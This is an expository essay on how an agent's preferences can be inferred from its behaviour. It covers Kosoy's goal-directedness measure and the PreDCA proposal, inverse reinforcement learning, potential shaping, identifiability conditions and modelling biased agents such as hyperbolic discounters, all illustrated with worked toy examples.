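Another counterexample in the discussion uses two utility functions that depend only on how long the agent and its environment keep repeating one action and one observation. They grow at different rates with the number of repetitions n, for example as 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 1 − 3⁻ⁿ. Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, always repeating the action is best for both functions, but they aren't locally equivalent. This policy is too simple to be perfectly goal-directed. The reader who constructed the counterexample suspected that the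 problem also affects perfectly goal-directed policies, but found it hard to construct an example.

The altered branch is more damaging because it applies to highly intelligent agents. When the score is finite, the altered function is penalised for the extra bits needed to encode "and 0 after this action". Kosoy chose perfect intelligence to simplify the problem, but a perfectly goal-directed policy has an infinite score. Subtracting a few bits from infinity changes nothing, so both functions tie for first place. According to a note added to the agenda, the conjecture is false as stated, but other versions might be true.

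### Agents that are part of the world

All these definitions assume that the observer already knows where the agent ends and its environment begins. Kosoy and Alexander Appel remove this assumption in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Their theory uses a hypothesis about the whole universe to determine which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a universe runs a test for prime numbers if a different answer from the test would make the universe look different.

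The theory then scores each program G by comparing its policy G* with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ:

$$g=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,L(\pi)\le L(G^{*})\,\big]$$

L is a loss, so lower is better. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program, g is 10. Kosoy and Appel don't define g for uncomputable agents, so there is no perfect agent here, but they expect programs with any finite g to exist. Such a program could obtain its own source code and search for a policy that comes arbitrarily close to the best.

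Kosoy built a proposal for AI alignment on this theory, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The AI looks for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then works out which of them are human, infers their utility functions and acts on a combination of them. The precursors were running before anyone switched the AI on, so the AI can't make its task easier by changing what they want. To infer a utility function, it uses

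$$P(U)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,U(\pi)\ge U(G^{*})\,\big]}$$

This favours goals that have short descriptions and that few random policies satisfy as well as G does. Each goal's score is g minus the length of the goal's description, both in bits.

Whether this requirement works depends largely on the baseline. Suppose a program makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices. A 100-bit goal explains 9,000 of them and leaves the rest open, while a 400-bit goal copies the entire program and explains all 10,000. If the baseline chooses by tossing coins, each explained choice adds one bit to the score, so the copy beats the short goal by 10,000 − 400 = 9,600 to 9,000 − 100 = 8,900. A reader of a summary of PreDCA raised this problem for human brains.

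Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline. Under that prior, random policies match the 400-bit program about once in 2⁴⁰⁰ draws, so the copy's score falls to about 0. If the policies that satisfy the short goal are rare enough to give a g of 350, that goal scores 250, well above the copy.

For people, g is finite, and Kosoy suspects that this makes their utility functions somewhat ambiguous. She thinks an AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. That is reasonable if the remaining candidates differ only in small ways, but the measure doesn't guarantee that they do.

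The physical theory also restricts which preferences an observer can find. Under its original form, running more computations never makes things worse, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel were unsure what to make of this. Kosoy has since noted in her agenda that a seemingly satisfactory solution now exists. She has also renamed PreDCA, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. In the agenda, she describes it as an informal approach to a rigorous protocol.

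### A goal and its negative

A simplicity prior can barely distinguish a preference from its reverse, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the complexity. Kosoy's measure distinguishes them easily. Suppose an observer claims that the hospital robot wants its rounds to be as long as possible. This goal has a complexity of perhaps 101, one more than its opposite. But the robot's rounds are the shortest available, so every other policy serves the new goal at least as well, including one with a complexity of 5. The result is 5 − 101 − 50 = −146, compared with 250 for short rounds.

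The minus signs no longer cancel because the definition allows only agents that seek high utility. A robot built like the value avoider, which stores a preference for long rounds but mistakenly searches for low numbers, would therefore still appear to want short rounds. An observer who also allowed agents that seek low utility would find that "wants long rounds, and does the opposite" scores about 249. PreDCA has access to the program but uses the source code mainly to locate the agent in the universe, so it wouldn't detect the error either.

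A reversed goal can also get a high score if the agent's beliefs are reversed too. Suppose a machine makes a medicine using a recipe that is very hard to find, and never learns what happens to the patients. It may understand the chemistry and want the patients to recover, or it may want to harm them and be wrong about which recipes are poisonous. The second explanation takes only a few more bits to state, so its g is nearly as high. If the machine saw the patients recover and carried on, the second explanation would have to include beliefs that resist the evidence, which would take more bits to state.

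Kosoy's original conjecture doesn't exclude the second explanation, because it evaluates each goal together with its accompanying beliefs. An observer who adopted both the wish to harm and the mistaken beliefs about chemistry would make the same medicine and have no regret. But someone trying to help the machine would correct those beliefs and then make poison.

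## What a fixed design leaves undetermined

An observer who allows reversed beliefs can't tell whether the medicine-making machine wants to heal its patients or harm them. Fixing the beliefs and the design in advance removes that doubt. But even if the agent is built exactly as the observer assumes, has no biases, and knows how its environment works, many preferences may still lead to the same behaviour. How many depends on the design.

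### An agent that always takes the best action

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who sees the best way to steer a system can work out which costs the steering keeps down, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Their condition, for rewards that depend only on the state, is that every action a satisfies

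$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

R lists the reward of each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each state under action a, P_π is the same table for the action the policy picks, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − βP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy forever. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the policy's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

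If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds for every policy. Further experiments can't change this. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents must therefore misjudge some agents that do care, because an indifferent agent can behave exactly as they do.

For an agent that always drinks tea, the inequality requires only that tea be worth at least as much as coffee and at least as much as water. Values of 1, 0.99 and −50 for tea, coffee and water meet both conditions, and so do 1, −50 and 0.99. We can therefore infer the agent's top choice from its habits, but not the order or spacing of the other two drinks.

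The loss of information can be large even in a richer environment. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They estimated the rewards from the agent's full policy in a single maze, using Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the policy. They tried 100 random mazes and several settings of the rule, and even the best combination of maze and setting misestimated at least one square's reward by more than 5.

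### What an agent's second choices reveal

A noisily rational agent sometimes takes coffee or water, and how often it does so shows how much less it values them. Its choice probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of λ times the values, so dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\lambda\,[\,v(a)-v(b)\,]$$

The drinks agent takes tea 70 per cent of the time, coffee 20 per cent and water 10 per cent. If λ is 1, tea is worth ln 3.5 = 1.25 more than coffee, and coffee is worth ln 2 = 0.69 more than water. If λ is 2, both gaps halve, to 0.63 and 0.35. The frequencies don't determine which λ is right, because λ and the values appear only multiplied together. An agent that cares twice as much about its drinks but is half as sensitive to differences in value would choose with the same frequencies.

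For many purposes this doesn't matter, because the ratio between the gaps stays the same. The host can now find out whether the agent would rather have a guaranteed coffee or an even chance of tea or water. With water at 0 and λ at 1, coffee is worth 0.69 and tea 1.95, so the gamble is worth 0.97 on average and beats the coffee, as it would for any positive λ.

Observers usually set λ to 1, which sets the unit of measurement. The design then determines the preference up to an added constant, as long as today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow.

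### Rewards now and rewards later

An observer learns less from how often an agent chooses each action when those choices affect the situations the agent faces later. The value of an action then includes both its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to, and the observer sees only the total.

Suppose Clara, a translator, works each day either at home or in a library, and decides each evening where to work the next day. A day in the library is worth 1 to her, a day at home is worth 0, and her discount factor is 0.5. She has both options wherever she is, so being in the library today is worth exactly 1 more than being at home. Choosing the library for tomorrow is therefore worth 0.5 more than choosing home. If she is noisily rational with λ = 1, she chooses the library 62 per cent of the time.

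Many other rewards would make her do the same. To construct one, give each state s any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here s′ is the next state and 𝔼 is the average over where the action might lead. This change is called *potential shaping*. With a potential of 0 for home and 4 for the library, Clara's rewards become:

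| Today | Tomorrow | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Home | Library | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2 | −2 |
| Library | Library | 1 | 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 3 |
| Library | Home | 1 | 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 5 |

Nothing Clara does would show whether she likes being in the library (the original reward) or hates setting out for it and is happiest when leaving (the new one).

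Adding up the changes along some paths that start in the library shows why. If she stays forever, she gains 2 each day, discounted by half each day, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. If she goes home at once and stays there, she gains 4 immediately and nothing afterwards. Setting out from home and then staying in the library changes the total by −2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 0, and setting out but returning the next day changes it by −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.

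The same thing happens on every infinite path. The potential of each state after the first is subtracted on the way in and added back on arrival, with the same discount, so only the first one survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,[\,\Phi(s_t)-\beta\,\Phi(s_{t+1})\,]=\Phi(s_0)$$

Every path from the library gains 4 and every path from home gains 0, so the change doesn't favour any plan over another with the same starting point. Clara's action values in the library all rise by 4, so the gaps between them stay the same, and so do her choice frequencies. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

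### Why only shaping remains

For a noisily rational agent, shaping is the only freedom left. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s, including the small bonus for keeping its choices varied. With λ at 1, the logarithm of each choice probability is the value of the action minus V(s), and the value of the action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

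$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Now take two rewards, r₁ and r₂, that produce the same policy, and subtract one equation from the other. The term ln π cancels and leaves

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],\qquad \Phi=V_1-V_2$$

This is a shaping change. According to Kang, the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the result for their field's models in 2002. Cao and colleagues state it for noisily rational agents, and add that any function V gives a reward that fits the policy. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves the 100 potentials, one per state, undetermined.

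Setting V to zero gives the reward that is easiest to obtain, the logarithm of the policy. It is the noisy counterpart of the greedy pair's reward, which counts whatever the agent does as best. For Clara, it makes choosing the library worth 0.5 more than choosing home, wherever she is, but gives her no preference for being at the library. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward as a starting point, since anyone who can predict the agent's choices already has it.

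A perfect optimiser's policy determines its reward less closely than this. All the rewards related by shaping still fit the policy, and so do many others, such as those with a value of −50 for coffee or water in the tea drinker's case.

### When the leftover freedom matters

Any of the remaining rewards can be used to compare plans for the same agent in the same environment. The rewards differ only by shaping, which changes the value of every plan from a given starting point by the same amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this and concludes that recovering the exact reward matters only for questions such as what would happen under new transitions or a new discount factor.

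To see the problem with new transitions, suppose Clara reaches the library by bus, and the bus now turns up on only half of all mornings. When it doesn't, she spends the day at home and can try again the next day. For simplicity, assume she always takes the best action. If she likes being in the library, trying each morning is worth 2/3 and staying at home is worth 0, and trying is worthwhile however rarely the bus runs. But under the reward in which she hates setting out, trying is worth −2/3 and staying is worth 0, and staying is better whenever the bus runs on less than two-thirds of mornings. If she actually likes being in the library, a helper who planned her week with this second reward would wrongly keep her at home.

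The problem is the penalty of 2 for setting out. Under the old bus service, the library's potential always offset it later. Now Clara incurs the penalty every time she sets out, but the potential offsets it only when the bus comes. If the observer had attached the penalty to arriving instead, the two would still cancel. But as long as setting out always led to arriving, Clara's behaviour couldn't show which of them she disliked.

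A change in patience has a similar effect. Suppose the discount factor rises to 0.9 and the changes in the table stay the same. Staying in the library forever now gains 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, while leaving at once still gains 4. The two paths no longer change by the same amount, so rewards that agreed at a discount factor of 0.5 can disagree at 0.9.

Some predictions about new circumstances are still safe. In the Danish car tax example that Rawat and Rust discuss, suppose a new tax only subtracts a known amount, in the units of the reward, from the reward for buying a car. If we subtract that amount from each of the remaining rewards, the resulting rewards still differ only by shaping, so they all predict the same purchases. A reform that changed how quickly cars wore out would alter the transitions, and the predictions could then differ.

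Skalse (2025) notes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that wrongly inferred aims can still be useful to an engineer if they help a machine imitate an expert, but not to someone who wants to understand a person.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The observer can remove the remaining freedom by assuming that the agent cares only about the state it is in, not what it does there. A shaping change is then permitted only if it has the same effect whichever action the agent takes. In Clara's case, choosing home subtracts half the potential of home, and choosing the library subtracts half the potential of the library. These amounts are equal only if the two potentials are equal, so the only freedom left is a constant, and the observer can conclude that she likes being in the library.

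Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, a noisily rational agent's behaviour fixes its reward up to a constant if and only if no potential other than a constant has, for every state, the same expected next value under all actions. The test is simpler when each action has a certain result. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, and the behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

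Strict alternation breaks these links. If every morning leads to an evening and every evening to a morning, then at a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every morning and subtracting 2 from that of every evening cancels out. The agent's choices don't affect how many mornings or evenings there will be, so we can't infer from them which it prefers.

The behaviour may also show that the assumption is false. If Clara cares only about where she is, the value of choosing the library over home doesn't depend on where she starts, so she should choose it equally often from both places. If she chose it 62 per cent of the time from home but 80 per cent from the library, no reward that depends only on where she is would fit. She might dislike the journey, for instance.

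Machine learning researchers sometimes make the assumption without checking it this closely. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's steps from a program's, while the program learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Researchers hope that the classifier will also separate reward from potential. Kang shows that, when each action has only one possible result and training succeeds perfectly, the classifier recovers only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which the observer could have got by counting the expert's choices. Recovering the reward from these probabilities requires that the reward depend only on the state, that each action have only one possible result, that the data cover a well-connected set of states, and that training reach its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the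 ambiguity returns.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state is not enough to identify a perfect optimiser's preferences from its behaviour in a single environment. The rewards in Amin and Singh's mazes depended only on the state, and behaviour in a single maze still did not determine them.

### An action of known value

Econometricians usually assume instead that in every state the observer already knows the reward of one action, an approach Magnac and Thesmar analysed in 2002. In Kang's example, a model of bus maintenance, a manager repeatedly decides whether to replace an engine, and the observer knows what a new engine costs.

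Call the known action a₀. Rearranging the equation for the reward gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\ln\pi(a_0\mid s)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_0]$$

Everything on the right is known except V, and because β is less than 1, exactly one V solves the equation. The observer can then calculate the reward of every other action.

Suppose an observer knows that choosing home is worth 0 to Clara when she is at home and 1 when she is in the library. She chooses home with probability 0.378, and −ln 0.378 is about 0.97. At home, V = 0.97 + 0.5V, so V is about 1.95. In the library, V = 1 + 0.97 + 0.5 × 1.95, or about 2.95. Putting these values of V into the reward equation gives the correct rewards for choosing the library, 0 from home and 1 from the library.

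Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. But the number still has to be right for the observer to predict behaviour in a new environment. In many models, the known reward is 0 in every state. An observer who assumed this about Clara would conclude that choosing the library is worth 0.5 wherever she is, and would predict that she'd keep setting out even if the bus never ran.

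*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* loosens the requirement from knowing the reward of one action in each state to knowing the average reward over several. In medicine, for example, there may be no treatment of known value, but records of how patients fared under standard care can supply an average for each condition.

A known deadline can also help an observer infer the reward. On the last evening before the process ends, Clara's choice has no future consequences, so it reflects only immediate reward. If she likes being in the library, she has no reason to favour either option and chooses each half the time. If she hates setting out and enjoys leaving, she chooses home 88 per cent of the time. Her choices one evening earlier then show how much more she values being in one place than the other. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and others,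 prove that a long enough record of choices before a known deadline can fix the reward up to a constant. Their result requires, among other conditions, that the reward does not change as the deadline approaches and that the observer knows what the ending is worth.

### Several environments or discount factors

An observer can also watch an agent with the same preferences act under different conditions. A shaping change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour when the bus is reliable does affect it when the bus is unreliable, so observing the agent in both conditions rules out rewards that fit its behaviour in only one.

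Cao and colleagues state the condition for two environments, which may differ in their transitions, their discount factors or both. Let w and w̃ be potentials for the two environments, and mark the second environment's discount factor and average with a tilde too. The pair of environments is *value-distinguishing* if

$$w(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\beta\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')\mid s,a]\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

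holds only when at least one of the potentials is constant. In that case, the behaviour of noisily rational agents with the same reward in both environments fixes the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive reading: the observer fails if shaping can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward in both environments.

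Clara's two bus services pass the test. Staying put works the same way under both, so each place must have the same potential in both environments. Setting out subtracts half the library's potential under the reliable service, and a quarter of the library's potential plus a quarter of home's under the unreliable one. These amounts are equal only if the two places have equal potentials, so no misleading change remains. Watching her with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would also work, provided the observer knew both factors.

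If two environments both alternate between mornings and evenings, an agent's behaviour in them can never show whether it prefers mornings or evenings, however much the environments differ otherwise. Not knowing this does no harm as long as the alternation continues.

The method is unreliable in practice when the two environments only narrowly pass the test. If the bus runs on 100 per cent of mornings in one environment and 99 per cent in the other, the condition holds, but Clara's behaviour hardly changes, so small errors in the measured frequencies become large errors in the inferred reward. The method also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two sets of choices as coming from two experts, which shows how strong this assumption is, since two people rarely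 want exactly the same thing.

If an agent always acts optimally, two environments are not generally enough to infer its rewards. Amin and Singh's unrestricted experimenter needs a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Even then, the multiplier on the rewards stays unknown, because scaling them all by a positive constant does not change which actions are optimal.

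### Choosing which environments to watch

Few experimenters can set every transition probability freely. Someone studying a mouse can move the walls of its maze but can't make it jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for experimenters who have a limited set of environments to choose from. After each experiment, the experimenter works out which rewards still fit the agent's behaviour and picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of them, however the agent behaves. If the best possible strategy narrows the possible rewards by some amount in n experiments, the greedy rule narrows them by nearly as much in n times a logarithmic factor. The exact calculation is usually impractical, so in their simulations Amin and Singh approximated it by sampling mazes and rewards.

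*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to prepare for new ones, whereas most earlier work aimed to reproduce behaviour in environments already seen.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends active choice to noisily rational experts and limited data. The setting suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction is easy but every demonstration needs a skilled operator. The learner has a fixed list of environments, and the goal is to infer a reward that works well in all of them.

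At first the learner goes through the list of environments in order, because its estimate of the reward is too unreliable to guide a choice. Once the estimate is reliable enough, the learner calculates how much each possible change in the reward would alter the expert's behaviour in each environment. Some changes, including shaping, have no effect on behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there will reveal them. A few demonstrations are enough to reveal a change that has a large effect. The learner picks the environment that would reveal most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

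Villin and colleagues prove that the worst regret across the list of environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. In an environment that isn't on the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally useful reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner knows, and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the learner is wrong about the noise, the results still hold with an extra error.

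### Acting well when several rewards remain

Sometimes no further experiments are possible. Most methods then pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no idea of how badly things might go if the choice is wrong. They propose choosing the action or plan x whose worst loss, over all the rewards that remain, is as small as possible:

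$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ L(r,x)$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of remaining rewards and L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward. They call the resulting number the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task.

Suppose a helper has to plan for Clara when the bus runs on half of all mornings, and only two rewards remain possible: she likes being in the library, or she hates setting out and enjoys leaving. Always trying for the library has a regret of 0 under the first reward and 2/3 under the second. Always staying at home has a regret of 2/3 under the first and 0 under the second. If the helper tosses a coin once to choose between these plans, the expected regret is 1/3 under either reward. No plan guarantees a lower regret, so the uninformativeness is 1/3. If the bus runs on 90 per cent of mornings, trying is best under both rewards, so the uninformativeness is 0 even though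 the helper still doesn't know what Clara likes.

This improves on an earlier test, which checked only whether all the remaining rewards were equivalent for the intended use. If they were not, the evidence failed, whether the possible loss was trivial or severe.

The result depends on how large the potentials can be. If the library's potential were 400 instead of 4, always trying would have a regret of about 133. Without a limit on the potentials, shaping can make the worst case arbitrarily bad. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which is information about the agent that didn't come from its behaviour.

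They also provide an algorithm for estimating how much better one plan is than another under the unknown reward. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences allowed by the rewards not yet ruled out, and that error is half the distance between the two. For a noisily rational agent whose full policy is known, the distance is zero in the environment where the agent was observed, because shaping never changes the difference between two plans with the same start. In a new environment, the distance can be so large that the observer can't tell which plan is better.

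## Building errors and false beliefs into the design

So far the observer has assumed that Clara knows how the buses run. If she wrongly believes that the bus never comes, she will stay at home however much she likes the library, and the observer will conclude that she doesn't like it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out part of a traveller's situation, the reward it learns can reflect her beliefs or constraints as well as her preferences.

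An observer can guard against this by adding the agent's beliefs and habitual errors to the design as further unknowns. The design class can then describe ordinary people, who forget, misjudge and give in to temptation. But more preferences also fit the same behaviour when the class is wider.

### Expecting sun or not minding rain

Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 2, in units of reward. Someone who thinks it will rain with probability q, and who loses w by getting wet, expects to lose qw by leaving the umbrella at home. She takes it if qw is more than 2. Nora and Rita both leave theirs behind:

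| | Probability she gives to rain | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, who expects sun | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Rita, who doesn't mind rain | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |

If both are noisily rational with λ = 1, each takes her umbrella on 27 per cent of mornings like this one. Their choices depend only on the product of q and w, so an observer could not tell them apart from any number of such mornings.

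In larger problems, the unknown beliefs far outnumber the data. In the environment with 100 states and four actions, the policy supplies only 300 numbers. Rawat and Rust count 40,000 entries in the table of the agent's beliefs about where each action leads, and the observer must infer the rewards as well.

The observer needs a situation in which one of the two is known to separate belief from desire. If it is already pouring when the two women leave the house, both know that it is raining. On such mornings Nora takes her umbrella almost every time, while Rita takes hers only 32 per cent of the time.

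A bet on the weather separates what Rita and Nora believe from what they prefer. Rita should accept a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, and Nora should refuse it, provided that money is worth the same to them in any weather. Whether they look at the forecast is also informative. Nora expects rain one morning in ten. With a perfect forecast, she would carry the umbrella only on those mornings, which would reduce her average loss from 1 to 0.2, so looking is worth 0.8 to her. Rita would leave her umbrella behind whatever the forecast, so looking is worth nothing to her.

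Economists usually fix the beliefs by assumption. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from records. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and Nora's case shows why. If it actually rains on 80 per cent of these mornings, an observer who assumes rational expectations will set q to 0.8 and conclude that she hardly minds getting wet.

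In some settings the observer can fix the reward instead. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, their choice of serve direction shows how they think each direction affects their chances. The researchers also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

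*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers an agent's preferences and beliefs together with one bias, *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward after a delay d at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k at 1 and d in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when day 30 arrives. The constant discount factor β never produces such reversals, because it shrinks value by the same proportion every day.

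A *Naive* agent doesn't foresee these changes of mind. A *Sophisticated* agent does, and plans around them. Evans and colleagues describe each agent by its utility function U, its initial beliefs p, its type Y (Naive, Sophisticated or not discounting at all), the strength of its discounting k and a noise setting α, which works like λ. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each combination after a sequence of actions:

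$$P(p,U,Y,k,\alpha\mid \text{actions})\ \propto\ P(\text{actions}\mid p,U,Y,k,\alpha)\;P(p,U,Y,k,\alpha)$$

The agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Her walk therefore makes no sense whether she wanted the cafe or wanted doughnuts from the start.

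It does make sense if she is Naive. Suppose the cafe is worth 12 to her and doughnuts 7, and that k is 1 per step. The cafe is 12 steps away, the nearer doughnut shop is 9, and the one on her route is two steps short of the cafe. These numbers are invented:

| | Discounted value at the start | Discounted value at the doughnut shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe | 12/13 = 0.92 | 12/3 = 4 |
| Doughnuts | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7 |

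Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated. She knows she would give in at the door, so she takes a detour of 15 steps to the cafe. At the start, the cafe by this route is worth 12/16 = 0.75 to her, which is still more than the nearer doughnut shop.

An observer can infer Alice's preferences from her walk. She set off for the cafe, so it must be worth at least 1.3 times as much to her as doughnuts. She gave in at the door, so the cafe must be worth less than three times as much. Evans and colleagues' program reaches a similar conclusion from its own version of the walk. Either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is Naive and prefers the cafe to doughnuts, but not by too much.

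If Beth's detour also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The program rates this explanation as plausible only if she both believed the shop was open and liked noodles a great deal. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

In another test, the agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once. A model that leaves out temptation explains this as a preference for doughnuts, with the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, which is only slightly better than even. The probability rises if the observer starts out more confident that the agent's choices aren't noisy.

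The researchers compared the program's inferences with people's. They showed 120 participants two walks that suggested a liking for the cafe, then a walk like Alice's or Beth's, and asked them to rate several explanations from 1 to 3. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Explanations such as a wish for variety, a love of long walks or a simple liking for doughnuts scored lower.

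The agreement shows that the model captures how people ordinarily explain each other, but it can't show that the explanations are true, because Alice is a path on a grid and has no tastes to check them against. The model and the participants may also share assumptions. The noise setting runs from random choice to perfect maximisation and never goes below zero, so the model excludes a value avoider, a possibility that probably occurred to few of the participants.

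### The wrong pill

Kosoy describes an ill agent that can take a conventional pill or a homeopathic one. It wants whichever works, but usually takes the wrong one. It starts out 90 per cent sure that the homeopathic pill is the one that works. Before choosing, it learns that a controlled trial favoured the conventional pill. Trials in its world are always right, but the agent realises this only if it has time to think.

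When the agent is in a hurry, it treats the trial as irrelevant and takes the homeopathic pill, which it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of working. When it has time, it works out that the trial and the truth must agree, and takes the conventional pill. If it has time on only one occasion in ten, it takes the wrong pill on the other nine.

A wish for whatever works, combined with the mistaken starting belief, explains both why the agent chooses homeopathy when hurried and why it switches whenever it has time to think. A liking for homeopathy, which an observer would infer from simply counting pills, doesn't explain the switch. In Kosoy's scheme, the occasions with time to think have the most influence on the inferred utility function. The hurried choices are mostly responses to situations that can't arise, in which a sound trial favours a useless pill.

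She applies the same idea to disputed concepts. Some aliens, for example, might hold red cubes sacred and find blue eggs abhorrent, but disagree about blue cubes. If enough thought would lead them all to class blue cubes with the sacred objects, an observer should infer that they already value blue cubes. The observer then has to predict what they would conclude, which is close to the sceptic's proposal for the committee.

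Kosoy worried about overfitting, because the observer chooses both the utility function and the starting beliefs. For example, the observer could suppose that the agent loves homeopathic pills and, when it has time to think, talks itself into a false theory that the conventional pill is homeopathic. Kosoy expected a correct formal theory to strike a balance, because outsiders find it natural to attribute human values to people without watching them think for very long. This is a reason to look for such a theory, but it doesn't show what the theory is.

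### Learning the design from examples

Evans and colleagues had to write hyperbolic discounting into their model by hand, and nobody has a complete list of human errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* whether a program could learn the errors from data instead. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses it. With a random-noise model, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

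The idea was tested on simulated agents in a grid with good and bad squares, where a move sometimes slipped sideways. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, as Alice and Beth do. Others over- or underestimated the risk of slipping, or saw only nearby rewards. A neural network served as the planner in place of a fixed design. Its layers imitate a standard planning method that repeatedly updates each square's value from its neighbours' values. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can then adjust the planner until it reproduces the behaviour, with the rewards held fixed, or adjust the rewards, with the planner held fixed.

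If the planner and the rewards are both unknown, any reward can again fit the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption of rationality with the weaker assumption that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they favoured simple planners. This still allowed reversing both the planner and the rewards, so in one version of their method they also assumed that the agent is close to optimal, and started the planner near the optimal one. In the other version, they supplied the rewards for some tasks, trained the planner on those tasks, and used it to infer the rewards in the rest.

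Learning the planner could infer better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

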